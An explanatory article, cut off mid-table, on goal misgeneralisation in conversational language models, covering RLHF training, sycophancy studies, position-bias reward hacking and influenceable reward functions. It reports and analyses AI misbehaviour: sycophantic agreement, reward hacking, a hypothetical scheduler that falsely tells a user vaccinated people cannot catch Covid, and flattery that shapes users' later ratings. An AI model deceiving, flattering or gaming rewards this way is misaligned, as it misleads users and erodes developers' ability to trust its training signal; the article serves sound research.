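# Goal misgeneralisation in language models that converse with users

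## What is goal misgeneralisation, and what changes when the environment is a person?

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an aim its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. It can happen because different aims may produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour only later. Researchers first demonstrated it in agents that play simple video games. It can also occur in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

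Developers want a chatbot to help its users, and they train it partly on signs of approval. In training, helping a user and getting the user to agree usually go together, so a model could learn either aim. Getting the user to agree would then be a proxy aim, meaning one that went along with the intended aim in training. The two aims lead to different behaviour when a user is wrong about something or wants something that wouldn't serve them well. Unlike a level in a video game, a user also replies to the model.

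### How a chat model is made

In the standard training recipe, described in Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Asked "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with the same question about Germany, because that extends the pattern.

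Next, developers fine-tune the model on examples. They collect prompts with good replies and continue the next-token training on them, but train the model to predict only the tokens of the reply. The model now answers the question about France with Paris. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT adopted, used roughly 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million.

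Up to this point the model has only imitated. To bring in judgement, people read two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a score r, and the gap between two scores translates into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of two points means a prediction that people will pick A about 88% of the time.

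The last step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The chat model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Researchers call the chat model in this role a policy: a rule that maps the conversation so far to a reply (strictly, to a probability for every possible reply). The training objective is the quantity that the algorithm tries to raise:

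average of r(x, y) − β × D(π, π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, D measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because the score only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximise the score without it ends up fitting the reward model's mistakes.

It matters for conversation that the prompts in this set-up come from a fixed dataset and that the reply has no influence on the next prompt. An episode consists of one prompt, one reply and one score. Lambert notes that developers can model several turns together, but that the horizon, the number of turns whose reward counts, is often one.

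Current training recipes have more stages. OpenAI describes training ChatGPT in the same order (a base model, fine-tuning on ideal responses, then reinforcement learning), but with reward signals from several sources in the last stage. Developers also reward mathematics and code answers that a program can check, and some train specialist models and distil them into one. After release, developers gather user feedback and often fine-tune the model further, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

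All of this training uses prompts and judgements that developers happened to collect, and users bring different ones. This difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

### Two functions that training cannot tell apart

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that best suits language models. It treats training as a search, guided by a scoring rule, for a function that maps inputs to outputs. Suppose two functions, f₁ and f₂, score equally well on the training data but give different outputs on the data met in use, where one of them does badly. Training could end at either function, because the score doesn't distinguish between them.

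In a toy example from the same paper, an assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for price, number of stops and night travel that reproduce a traveller's past choices. The traveller's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so the traveller dislikes all three, stops most and price least. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights. The first three rows of the table show one of the past occasions from the example. The last two are an added illustration with the same weights.

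| Flight on offer | Score with true weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: non-stop, night, price 7 (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: one stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past: one stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Later: non-stop, day, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Later: non-stop, night, price 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights lead to the flight the traveller chose. The traveller's dislike of stops decided that choice, so it gave almost no information about their other preferences. When two non-stop flights are available, the assistant books the expensive night flight, even though none of its training labels were wrong.

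Plenty of ordinary errors also fit the two-function picture, so Shah and colleagues add conditions for calling an error a matter of goals. Their examples had to meet three:

- Misgeneralisation: the model behaves well in training and badly in use, with no further training in between.
- Robust capabilities: it visibly keeps its abilities in the new setting.
- Attributable goal: there is some non-trivial task on which its behaviour in the new setting is close to the best possible.

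Their formal definition also requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count a model as capable if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, would get it to do the task well, and they call this wording provisional.

Under this definition, attributing a goal to a system means describing what its behaviour achieves. The system need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it. The concept can therefore be applied to systems whose workings nobody understands, but the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

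The first experiments were with game agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

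When several functions score equally well in training, which one the model learns depends, according to Shah and colleagues, on chance and on inductive biases (the leanings of the network and the training algorithm towards some solutions over others). Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this selection in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned the model on an even mixture of two characters. One answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B"; the other did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning only on prompts with the A label and rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under the A label, but fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions under the B label.

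The reward was correct throughout, and the model could clearly still answer. Refusal is admittedly a minimal goal, but a variant of the experiment comes closer to the third condition. In that variant, each character, under the wrong label, named the option after the correct one, which a model can do reliably only if it can identify the correct one. Training under either label again damaged performance under the other.

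Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which the component policies stay fixed and training changes only their weights in the mixture. Components that earn less than the maximum reward fade out, and any initial lead grows among those that tie for the maximum. If "help the user" and "please the user" earned exactly the same reward in training, whichever was more likely at the start would pull further ahead in this simplified model. Applying the model to these two goals is an extrapolation, though, and the team deliberately built in the failure they observed. They do not expect their construction to resemble natural failures closely.

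### Two dialogues

The clearest early case of goal misgeneralisation in a dialogue comes from a 2022 experiment. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten short dialogues. In each, a person asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asked for each unknown in turn before giving the answer. The team then tested Gopher on expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

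Gopher asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and it answered 8 once the user had supplied the value 6. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account for general readers, reports that the model always asked the user at least one question. The instruction in the prompt was sound, since it described a computer that asks for unknown values and gives the result once it has them all. But all ten examples were equally consistent with "ask for what is missing" and "ask something, then answer".

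The case meets the three conditions reasonably well. The behaviour is wrong, Gopher's arithmetic is still mostly correct (though in one published dialogue it evaluates 6 + u as −4 when u is −4), and "query at least once, then compute" describes what it does. However, Gopher learned the pattern from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights, so the case counts only because the definition covers any kind of learning. Shah and colleagues also say they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the result does not indicate how often it arises when nobody is trying to produce it, let alone in current chat models.

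The other case, from the same paper, is an invented dialogue with an assistant that arranges a woman's social life. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Alice liked to meet friends in restaurants, and the assistant learned to book restaurants instead of learning to arrange whatever she prefers. During the pandemic, Alice wants to catch up with a friend and asks for a video call. The assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry at a Thai place. She replies that she would rather not get sick. The assistant then tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch Covid. Alice says she did not know that and agrees to go.

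Gopher's superfluous question took a few seconds of the user's time. In the invented case, what Alice wants conflicts with the assistant's learned aim, so the assistant changes her mind by giving her a false belief. The story's premises don't fully explain this behaviour. A fixed habit of booking restaurants would produce an unwanted reservation, which Alice could cancel. To persuade her, the assistant must also treat her refusal as something to overcome, and the sample training dialogue, in which she accepts the first suggestion, gives no reason to expect that. The story shows what such a failure could look like, but experiments are needed to find out whether any training process produces one.

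### A person in place of a game level

Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Its actions change the room's temperature, but not the physics of heating or which temperatures earn a point. Much of this simplicity is lost when the environment is a person instead of a room.

The user reacts to each reply, and that reaction becomes part of the model's next input, so a chat model influences its own later prompts. Training with one prompt and one reply per episode doesn't include this feedback, so use differs from training even when the user does nothing unusual. The model's own outputs can widen that difference, an effect known as auto-induced distributional shift.

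Users also reveal who they are, sometimes deliberately and often through their vocabulary, their mistakes and what they choose to ask, and a policy can condition its behaviour on these cues. In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a meaningless label was enough to switch a model from right answers to refusals. A stated profession or an evident wish for reassurance might conceivably have a similar effect. A model could then behave well with the people who check its answers and worse with those who don't, though the experiment tested neither possibility.

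The source of the reward can also change. In CoinRun, a program gives the reward and always correctly detects whether the agent has the coin. With a deployed chatbot, the user's reactions may train the next version. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as a reward signal for an update in April 2025, according to *Lecture 9*, lecture notes that accompany the RLHF Book. If such ratings reward the wrong behaviour, the fault lies in the reward itself. Researchers call this specification gaming, and it is a rival explanation for much of what looks like a misgeneralised goal.

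The people who give these ratings read the model's reply, but they seldom see which evidence it left out or what it would have told someone with the opposite opinion. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. They class this as a flaw in the specified goal. Whether it is that or goal misgeneralisation, the failure depends on an evaluator who cannot check everything.

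The last difference is that a conversation can change the person. Someone may come away with a new belief, want or habit, and will judge the next reply accordingly. A model could therefore gain a person's approval by changing what they want instead of giving them what they originally wanted.

### Exploiting a reaction and shaping one

A model can win a user's approval in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can exploit the user's reactions by giving them what they already tend to reward, or shape those reactions by changing what the user believes, wants, does or notices so that later feedback is more favourable.

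Let F(y, u) be the feedback that a user in state u gives to reply y. A model exploits the user's reaction when it produces a reply for which F is high and u stays unchanged. It shapes the reaction when a reply moves the user from u to a new state u′, and a later reply y′ gets higher feedback than it would have in u, that is, F(y′, u′) > F(y′, u).

If a user already believes that vaccination rules out infection, a model that agrees because users like agreement exploits that belief. The hypothetical scheduler shapes a reaction, because it gave Alice a belief she did not already hold and she consented as a result. Gopher did neither, since its user gave no ratings and it gained nothing by asking the pointless question.

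In the definition of shaping, "so that" means that the behaviour is rewarded because of the change it causes in the user. Like the behavioural definition of a goal, it does not imply a plan. Not every change in a user is suspect. A good explanation of compound interest also changes what someone believes, and may well lead them to respond more warmly the next day. It differs from the scheduler's claim in whether the new belief is true and whether it serves the user, neither of which a rating measures.

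Exploitation and shaping also call for different evidence. Replies and their ratings can reveal exploitation if someone checks the replies against the facts or the users' interests. To establish shaping, an investigator has to know what users believed or wanted before and after the conversation, and whether any change led to better feedback later. Either pattern could come from a learned goal, a faulty reward or imitation of flattering text, so finding one doesn't establish its cause.

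## Has the model learned the wrong goal, or was it rewarded for the wrong thing?

Sycophancy is agreement, flattery or validation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. It is a good test case because identical sycophantic replies can have different causes. A model that confirms a user's wrong sum may have learned to agree with users even though the feedback rewarded only correct answers, or it may have learned to agree because the feedback rewarded agreement.

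The error can enter at four points:

- Annotators may prefer an agreeable reply to a true one.
- The reward model may learn from sound judgements but score new replies in ways the annotators would not.
- The policy may earn high scores in training by a rule that fails in new conversations.
- Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples may already have produced the habit, and reinforcement learning may have left it in place.

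### The diagnostic question

One test is to ask how the original feedback would have scored a bad reply from actual use. If the score is high, the feedback itself rewards the unwanted behaviour, which is specification gaming. One example is a Meta chatbot that began saying "bye" because its reward favoured such replies. If the score is low and the model was capable of a better reply, this suggests goal misgeneralisation. In that case the feedback was correct but underspecified, in the wording of Shah and colleagues, because more than one goal fitted it.

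Annotators and a reward model both score a chat model's replies, so an investigator has to check both. If the annotators would have approved the bad reply, the fault lies in their judgement or their instructions. If they would have rejected it but the reward model scores it highly, the reward model has generalised badly and the policy has only done what it was rewarded for. Shah and colleagues treat the scoring function that developers use as the specification, so under their scheme this second case is a flawed specification, even though every human label was right.

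The fault lies in the policy only when both scores are low. Even then, the investigator needs a saved copy of the model from before reinforcement learning to tell whether the model learned a rule from the reward or kept an earlier habit that the reward failed to remove.

### A thousand dialogues

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 dialogues in which a user states a view, and the user is right in 980 of them. A policy earns one point whenever it gives the reply that annotators prefer. One policy always gives the true answer and another always agrees with the user. They differ only in the 20 dialogues where the user is wrong, so the annotators' preferences in those 20 determine which policy scores higher.

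| | Annotators prefer the truth in all 20 | Annotators prefer agreement in 12 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful policy, training score | 1,000 | 988 |
| Agreeing policy, training score | 980 | 992 |
| Agreeing policy, correct replies in use | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, we assume that users of the finished product are wrong 30% of the time. The agreeing policy then misleads them equally often under either history, so counting its mistakes can't show which history produced it. To find that out, we have to look at the labels on 20 old dialogues.

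The agreeing policy scores higher on the feedback when twelve labels are bad. If no labels are bad, the truthful policy scores 2% higher, and perfect optimisation would find it. But that lead is small enough that training could miss it if it stopped early or if the reward model failed to capture a few exceptions.

Experiments with game agents give mixed results on whether so few exceptions are enough. A similar share was largely enough in CoinRun, but not in a game that Shah and colleagues built, where an agent earned points for apples, lost them to monsters and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and collected fewer apples as a result, although shields had never earned it points. Training had included the information needed to distinguish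 collecting shields from earning points, but the agent still ended up somewhere between the two aims.

Language models can also learn unwarranted agreement from correct data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on mathematics data in which the user was always right. The model learned to confirm users' wrong solutions as well. It was trained on examples, with no reward involved.

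### A correct reward and the wrong rule

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the equivalent experiment with reinforcement learning in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models from three families on 1,266 school-level word problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A. A control group trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. The reward depended on choosing the correct option and using the correct format. Every label was therefore correct, but when the answer was always A, picking A earned the same reward as solving the problem. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

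Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, scored about 67% after training with the answer's position shuffled, and chose A about a third of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and scored about 26%, which is roughly chance level. Llama 3.1-8B scored 31%, compared with 82% in the comparison condition. The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy under the same reward. But size alone did not predict which models would fail, and how strongly models favoured A varied between repeated runs.

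The models could still do the arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues checked how often the written reasoning reached the correct number but the model selected a wrong option. This happened in about 29% of the Qwen2.5-1.5B model's answers, and almost never after shuffled training. In one answer, the model explicitly ruled out A in its reasoning and then selected A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, the numeric check gave a rate of 19%, while a second check, in which another language model judged the reasoning, gave 66%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how it is measured.

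The study's title uses the term "reward hacking", while its abstract uses "goal misgeneralisation". The diagnostic question shows that this is goal misgeneralisation, since a wrong answer at option A would have received no reward for correctness. The result shows that a competent model can learn a bad rule from a correct reward. It does not show how often this happens by accident, because the team made the shortcut work on every training example, and real conversations seldom contain a shortcut that always works.

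### What annotators actually prefer

Researchers looking for the cause of sycophancy first suspected the annotators. In the classic analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied models that have long since been replaced. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Any single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by at most about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

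They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but they lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was demanding because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, selected using another reward model. Crowd-workers mostly preferred the explained corrections to the endorsements, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors reflect difficulty in judging the facts more than pleasure at hearing agreement.

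More recent work from Meta supports a narrower criticism of annotators. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) considered whether agreement was appropriate before counting it as sycophancy. In three datasets of human comparisons, they measured how often people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where members of the public compare models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which used annotators in five countries). Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

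Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. Where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but went against it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The preference appears to depend a good deal on who judges and what instructions they are given.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. This matches the first column of the table above. They audited the labels without training a model on them, so the effect remains a possibility. If it occurred in the reward model, the policy would be scored wrongly even though the human labels were sound.

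Their other training experiment points much more clearly to a fault in the reward. Many developers now use a language model instead of a person to judge replies. The team had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained Llama 3.2 3B against 20 such sets of instructions, and against 20 sets that rewarded the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training on the original values and 36.9% after training on their opposites. All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps to almost three after 1,000.

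Here the fault lies in the reward, because the judge's instructions would have led it to score the bad reply well. The effect is small, however, and the team had searched for values likely to produce it. Twenty values drawn at random gave gaps in both directions.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A slight bias in the reward can become a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when. Their analysis starts from the training objective given earlier, average reward minus β times the distance from the starting policy π₀. Write k for 1/β, so that a larger k means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the objective is

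π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(k·r(y)) / Z

The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. It then divides by Z, the average of that factor over the starting policy's replies, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Now take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. Let p be the starting probability of an agreeing reply. Let m₁ be the average of e^(k·r) over the agreeing replies and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreement is

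p′ = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The denominator is Z again. Subtracting p gives the change:

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Training therefore increases sycophancy on this prompt exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes little when the starting policy almost never or almost always agrees. Suppose every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply, and the starting policy agrees 20% of the time. The probability of agreeing rises to about 40% with k = 1 and about 65% with k = 2, although the reward is the same in both cases.

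When k is small, e^(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, so agreement grows if agreeing replies have a higher mean reward than corrections. As k increases and optimisation becomes harder, the highest rewards matter more. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections have a mean reward of only 0.5, so training with a small k favours agreement. At k = 1, the correction that scores 5 dominates the average of e^(k·r), and training favours correction.

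If the reward model fits people's choices exactly, the difference in reward comes from their preferences. Suppose people prefer one reply to another with probability P. Under the formula that links scores to preferences, the first reply's score minus the second's equals the log-odds of that preference, log(P / (1 − P)). The mean advantage of agreeing replies over correcting ones is therefore the average of these log-odds over only the pairs with one reply of each kind.

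Averages of log-odds can differ from a majority vote. Suppose nine agreeing replies in ten beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so blatantly false that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds is slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), and gentle training would reduce it. Counting how often annotators favoured agreement, as in the audits above, is therefore not quite enough to tell whether training will increase or reduce it.

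Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by adding a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher mean score. They then drew several replies from a separate model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. The separate model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

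The mixed direction is consistent with earlier findings by Sharma and colleagues. Selecting replies with the Claude 2 reward model made some kinds of sycophancy rarer, but during reinforcement learning Claude 2 became more likely to tailor feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it and to repeat a user's mistakes. If the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, the effect of training on sycophancy depends on which prompts the developer uses.

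Shapira and colleagues' experiments do not establish their conclusion that sycophancy reflects people's preferences more than a failure of reward modelling. Their derivation assumes that the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly and that the policy can choose the best distribution of responses for each prompt separately. Under these assumptions, nothing generalises from one prompt to another, so the annotators are the only possible source of error.

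Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons. When one scores a false reply highly, its annotators may have liked such replies, or it may have extrapolated wrongly from good labels. The team compared the scores with the facts rather than with new human judgements, so either explanation is possible. The agreeing and correcting replies also came from different instructions, so some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. These uncertainties don't affect the condition m₁ > m₀, which holds wherever the reward came from. The same analysis also yields a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase.

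### Habits older than the reward

The amplification formula requires a starting policy that sometimes agrees with the user. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and inferred that earlier training had probably contributed. They also noted that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

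*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares successive checkpoints of three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu 3, and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, with preference training playing a secondary role. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts conflicting earlier results: one study found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but a later attempt to find it in OpenAI's base models failed. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that sycophancy increased with both model size and instruction tuning in Google's PaLM models. These models would endorse an obviously false sum to follow a user's opinion, even though they could recognise it as false.

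*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a model can also pick up sycophantic agreement from the models that wrote its training replies, even when the data look neutral. Contrastive preference optimization trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. A person reading these pairs would find no label that rewards agreement with a false claim.

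These results make it unlikely that annotators' preference for agreement is the whole explanation. But they don't rule out a flawed reward, because training that leaves a bad habit in place hasn't penalised it enough, and the amplification analysis shows how a modest habit can grow.

### The InstructGPT case

Developers rarely keep the evidence needed to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or was rewarded for the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues faced this problem with InstructGPT. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice, such as switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

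OpenAI wanted a model that was helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues speculated that the model's fine-tuning had included few harmful requests. The goals "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the request is harmless" lead to the same reply when the request is harmless, so the model could have learned the first goal when its developers intended the second, which would be goal misgeneralisation.

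However, OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness before truthfulness and harmlessness during training. The labellers may well have preferred the advice on shoplifting, in which case the model was rewarded for the wrong thing. One of InstructGPT's developers, asked privately, guessed that the rewards for such answers had been noisy, with some labellers favouring the harmful reply and others not. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

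When labellers disagree, even complete records of the original feedback contain no single verdict on the reply. Whether the model learned the wrong goal or was rewarded for the wrong thing then depends on proportions, like the 12 out of 20 in the example. It also depends on whether one looks at the labellers' instructions, their individual choices or the reward model that averaged them. An outsider would have even less evidence about a current chatbot, whose training combines several reward signals and text from other models.

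### Does the word "goal" explain anything?

Some would object to saying that a model has acquired a goal, even where the reward was correct. Shah and colleagues use "goal" in a weak sense, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having aims when doing so predicts its behaviour. A sceptic can reply that sycophancy is a learned habit, or that the model is imitating an eager-to-please assistant, a character assembled from text about such people. Another sceptic finds talk of goals unnecessary because "flawed reward" already describes what happened.

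These readings become useful once they predict different behaviour. Suppose a user asks for harsh criticism of an essay and will be annoyed by anything less. A model that seeks approval should criticise the essay harshly, while a model with a habit of praise should still praise it. A model imitating a character should respond in keeping with the rest of that character's personality, and its response should change if the conversation casts it as a stern editor. If a flawed reward fully explains the behaviour, the model should write whatever its annotators would have rated highest for that request.

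Existing results rule out only the simplest explanations of what the model learned. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues studied praised a text more when users said they liked it and criticised it more when users said they disliked it. A fixed habit of praise cannot explain the criticism, but either a rule such as "match the stated opinion" or an aim of winning approval can. To tell these two apart, researchers would need to test a situation in which agreement displeases the user, which Sharma and colleagues did not do.

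The behaviour of the models trained to pick option A looks much more like habit. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A, and never when it was B. Its choice followed the position of the options, not their content. This was a single prompt, sampled 50 times in each arrangement, but it shows how swapping the options can distinguish a preference for harm from a habit of picking A. "Pick A" is also too trivial a task to count comfortably as a goal under Shah and colleagues' third condition.

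Studies cited in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* found that agreement and flattery correspond to separate directions in a model's internal activity, and that sycophancy has a direction independent of truthfulness. These findings fit the idea that models learn several distinct habits better than the idea that they learn one drive to please, though a single aim could work through several mechanisms.

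The objection that a flawed reward explains everything is strong where annotators rewarded the bad reply, but it fails where they did not, and the two cases need different fixes. Suppose the developer adds cases to the earlier example until users are wrong in 300 of the thousand dialogues. If annotators always prefer the truth, the agreeing policy scores 700 against the truthful policy's 1,000, and training will very probably eliminate it, so more varied dialogues were the right fix. If annotators still prefer agreement in 60% of the cases where users are wrong, the agreeing policy scores 880 against 820. Its lead has grown from 4 points to 60, so the extra data have made the problem worse, and the developer needed better judgements from annotators instead.

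Correct feedback and varied data may not immediately remove a learned preference, either. Mishra and colleagues gave their option-A models 200 further training steps with the answers shuffled. Some recovered, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the training problems. By then neither the reward nor the data favoured A, so any explanation has to include what the models had already learned.

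"Habit" is an adequate word for what remains. "Goal" would be more informative if a model kept pursuing the same result by new means when the old ones stopped working. The imagined scheduler does this when it tries to change Alice's mind after she refuses the restaurant.

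## When does training reward a model for changing the user?

Training can reward a model for changing a user if a reply alters how the user judges later replies and those judgements count towards the earlier reply's reward. A two-turn conversation with invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose an honest reply earns a thumbs-up with probability 0.6, and so does the reply after it. The model can then expect 1.2 thumbs-ups in total. A flattering reply earns one with probability only 0.5, because some users see through it, but half the time it makes the user trusting. A trusting user approves of the next reply with probability 0.9, and any other user with probability 0.6. The expected total is

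0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.25

The honest reply earns more reward than the flattering one if training counts only the first turn (0.6 to 0.5), but less if it counts both turns (1.2 to 1.25). The second reply is the same in both conversations, and it earns more after flattery only because the flattering reply changed how the user reacts.

Flattery reduces thumbs-ups by 0.1 on the first turn and adds 0.3 on the second if it gains the user's trust. Over two turns, it increases the total if it succeeds more than a third of the time. If the trust lasts, the advantage grows with each turn. At a 50% success rate, the flattering opening is ahead by 0.05 thumbs-ups after two turns and 0.5 after five.

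### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the general theory. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward from a fixed function. In their version, the reward function belongs to a person and can change. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process and write it as a tuple (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ):

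- S is the set of outside states, such as the conversation so far.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions, which for a chatbot are its replies.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
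- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to that step.

In the two-turn example, Θ contains an ordinary user and a trusting user, and T includes the 50% chance that flattery makes the ordinary user trusting.

Because the reward function R_θ depends on a person's cognitive state θ, a person in one state can judge what happens to them in another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose feed can expose him to conspiracy theories. In his ordinary state, Bob scores each exposure at −100 and each step without one at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each exposure at 100 and each step without one at −100. Each version of Bob scores every step, including those he would spend as the other version. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

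Even if we treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the world, we still have to decide which version of Bob provides the scores that apply at each step.

Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they will pass through, compared with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This definition covers side effects as well as deliberate manipulation, so the presence of an incentive doesn't show whether a model aims to change anyone.

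### Whose judgement counts

The result of the two-turn example can reverse depending on whose judgement the developer counts. The table assumes that a trusting user, looking back, would also approve of the flattering reply with probability 0.9.

| Whose approval counts | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| The user's on the first turn only | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The user's at each moment | 1.2 | 1.25 |
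| The original user's, for both turns | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| The final user's, looking back on both turns | 1.2 | 1.45 |

The second reply scores 0.6 by the original user's standards whether or not the user has become trusting, so flattery can't raise its score. Flattery scores highest under the final user's standards, because if it makes the user trusting, the flattering reply also gets a higher score.

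Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and work out the optimal policy for each in several toy cases. Besides Bob's case, they consider one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man named Derek whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. In a third case, a news service's clickbait pleases readers at first and then disillusions them.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob, initially ordinary | Derek | News service |
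|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's own | Exposes him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait on the last step |
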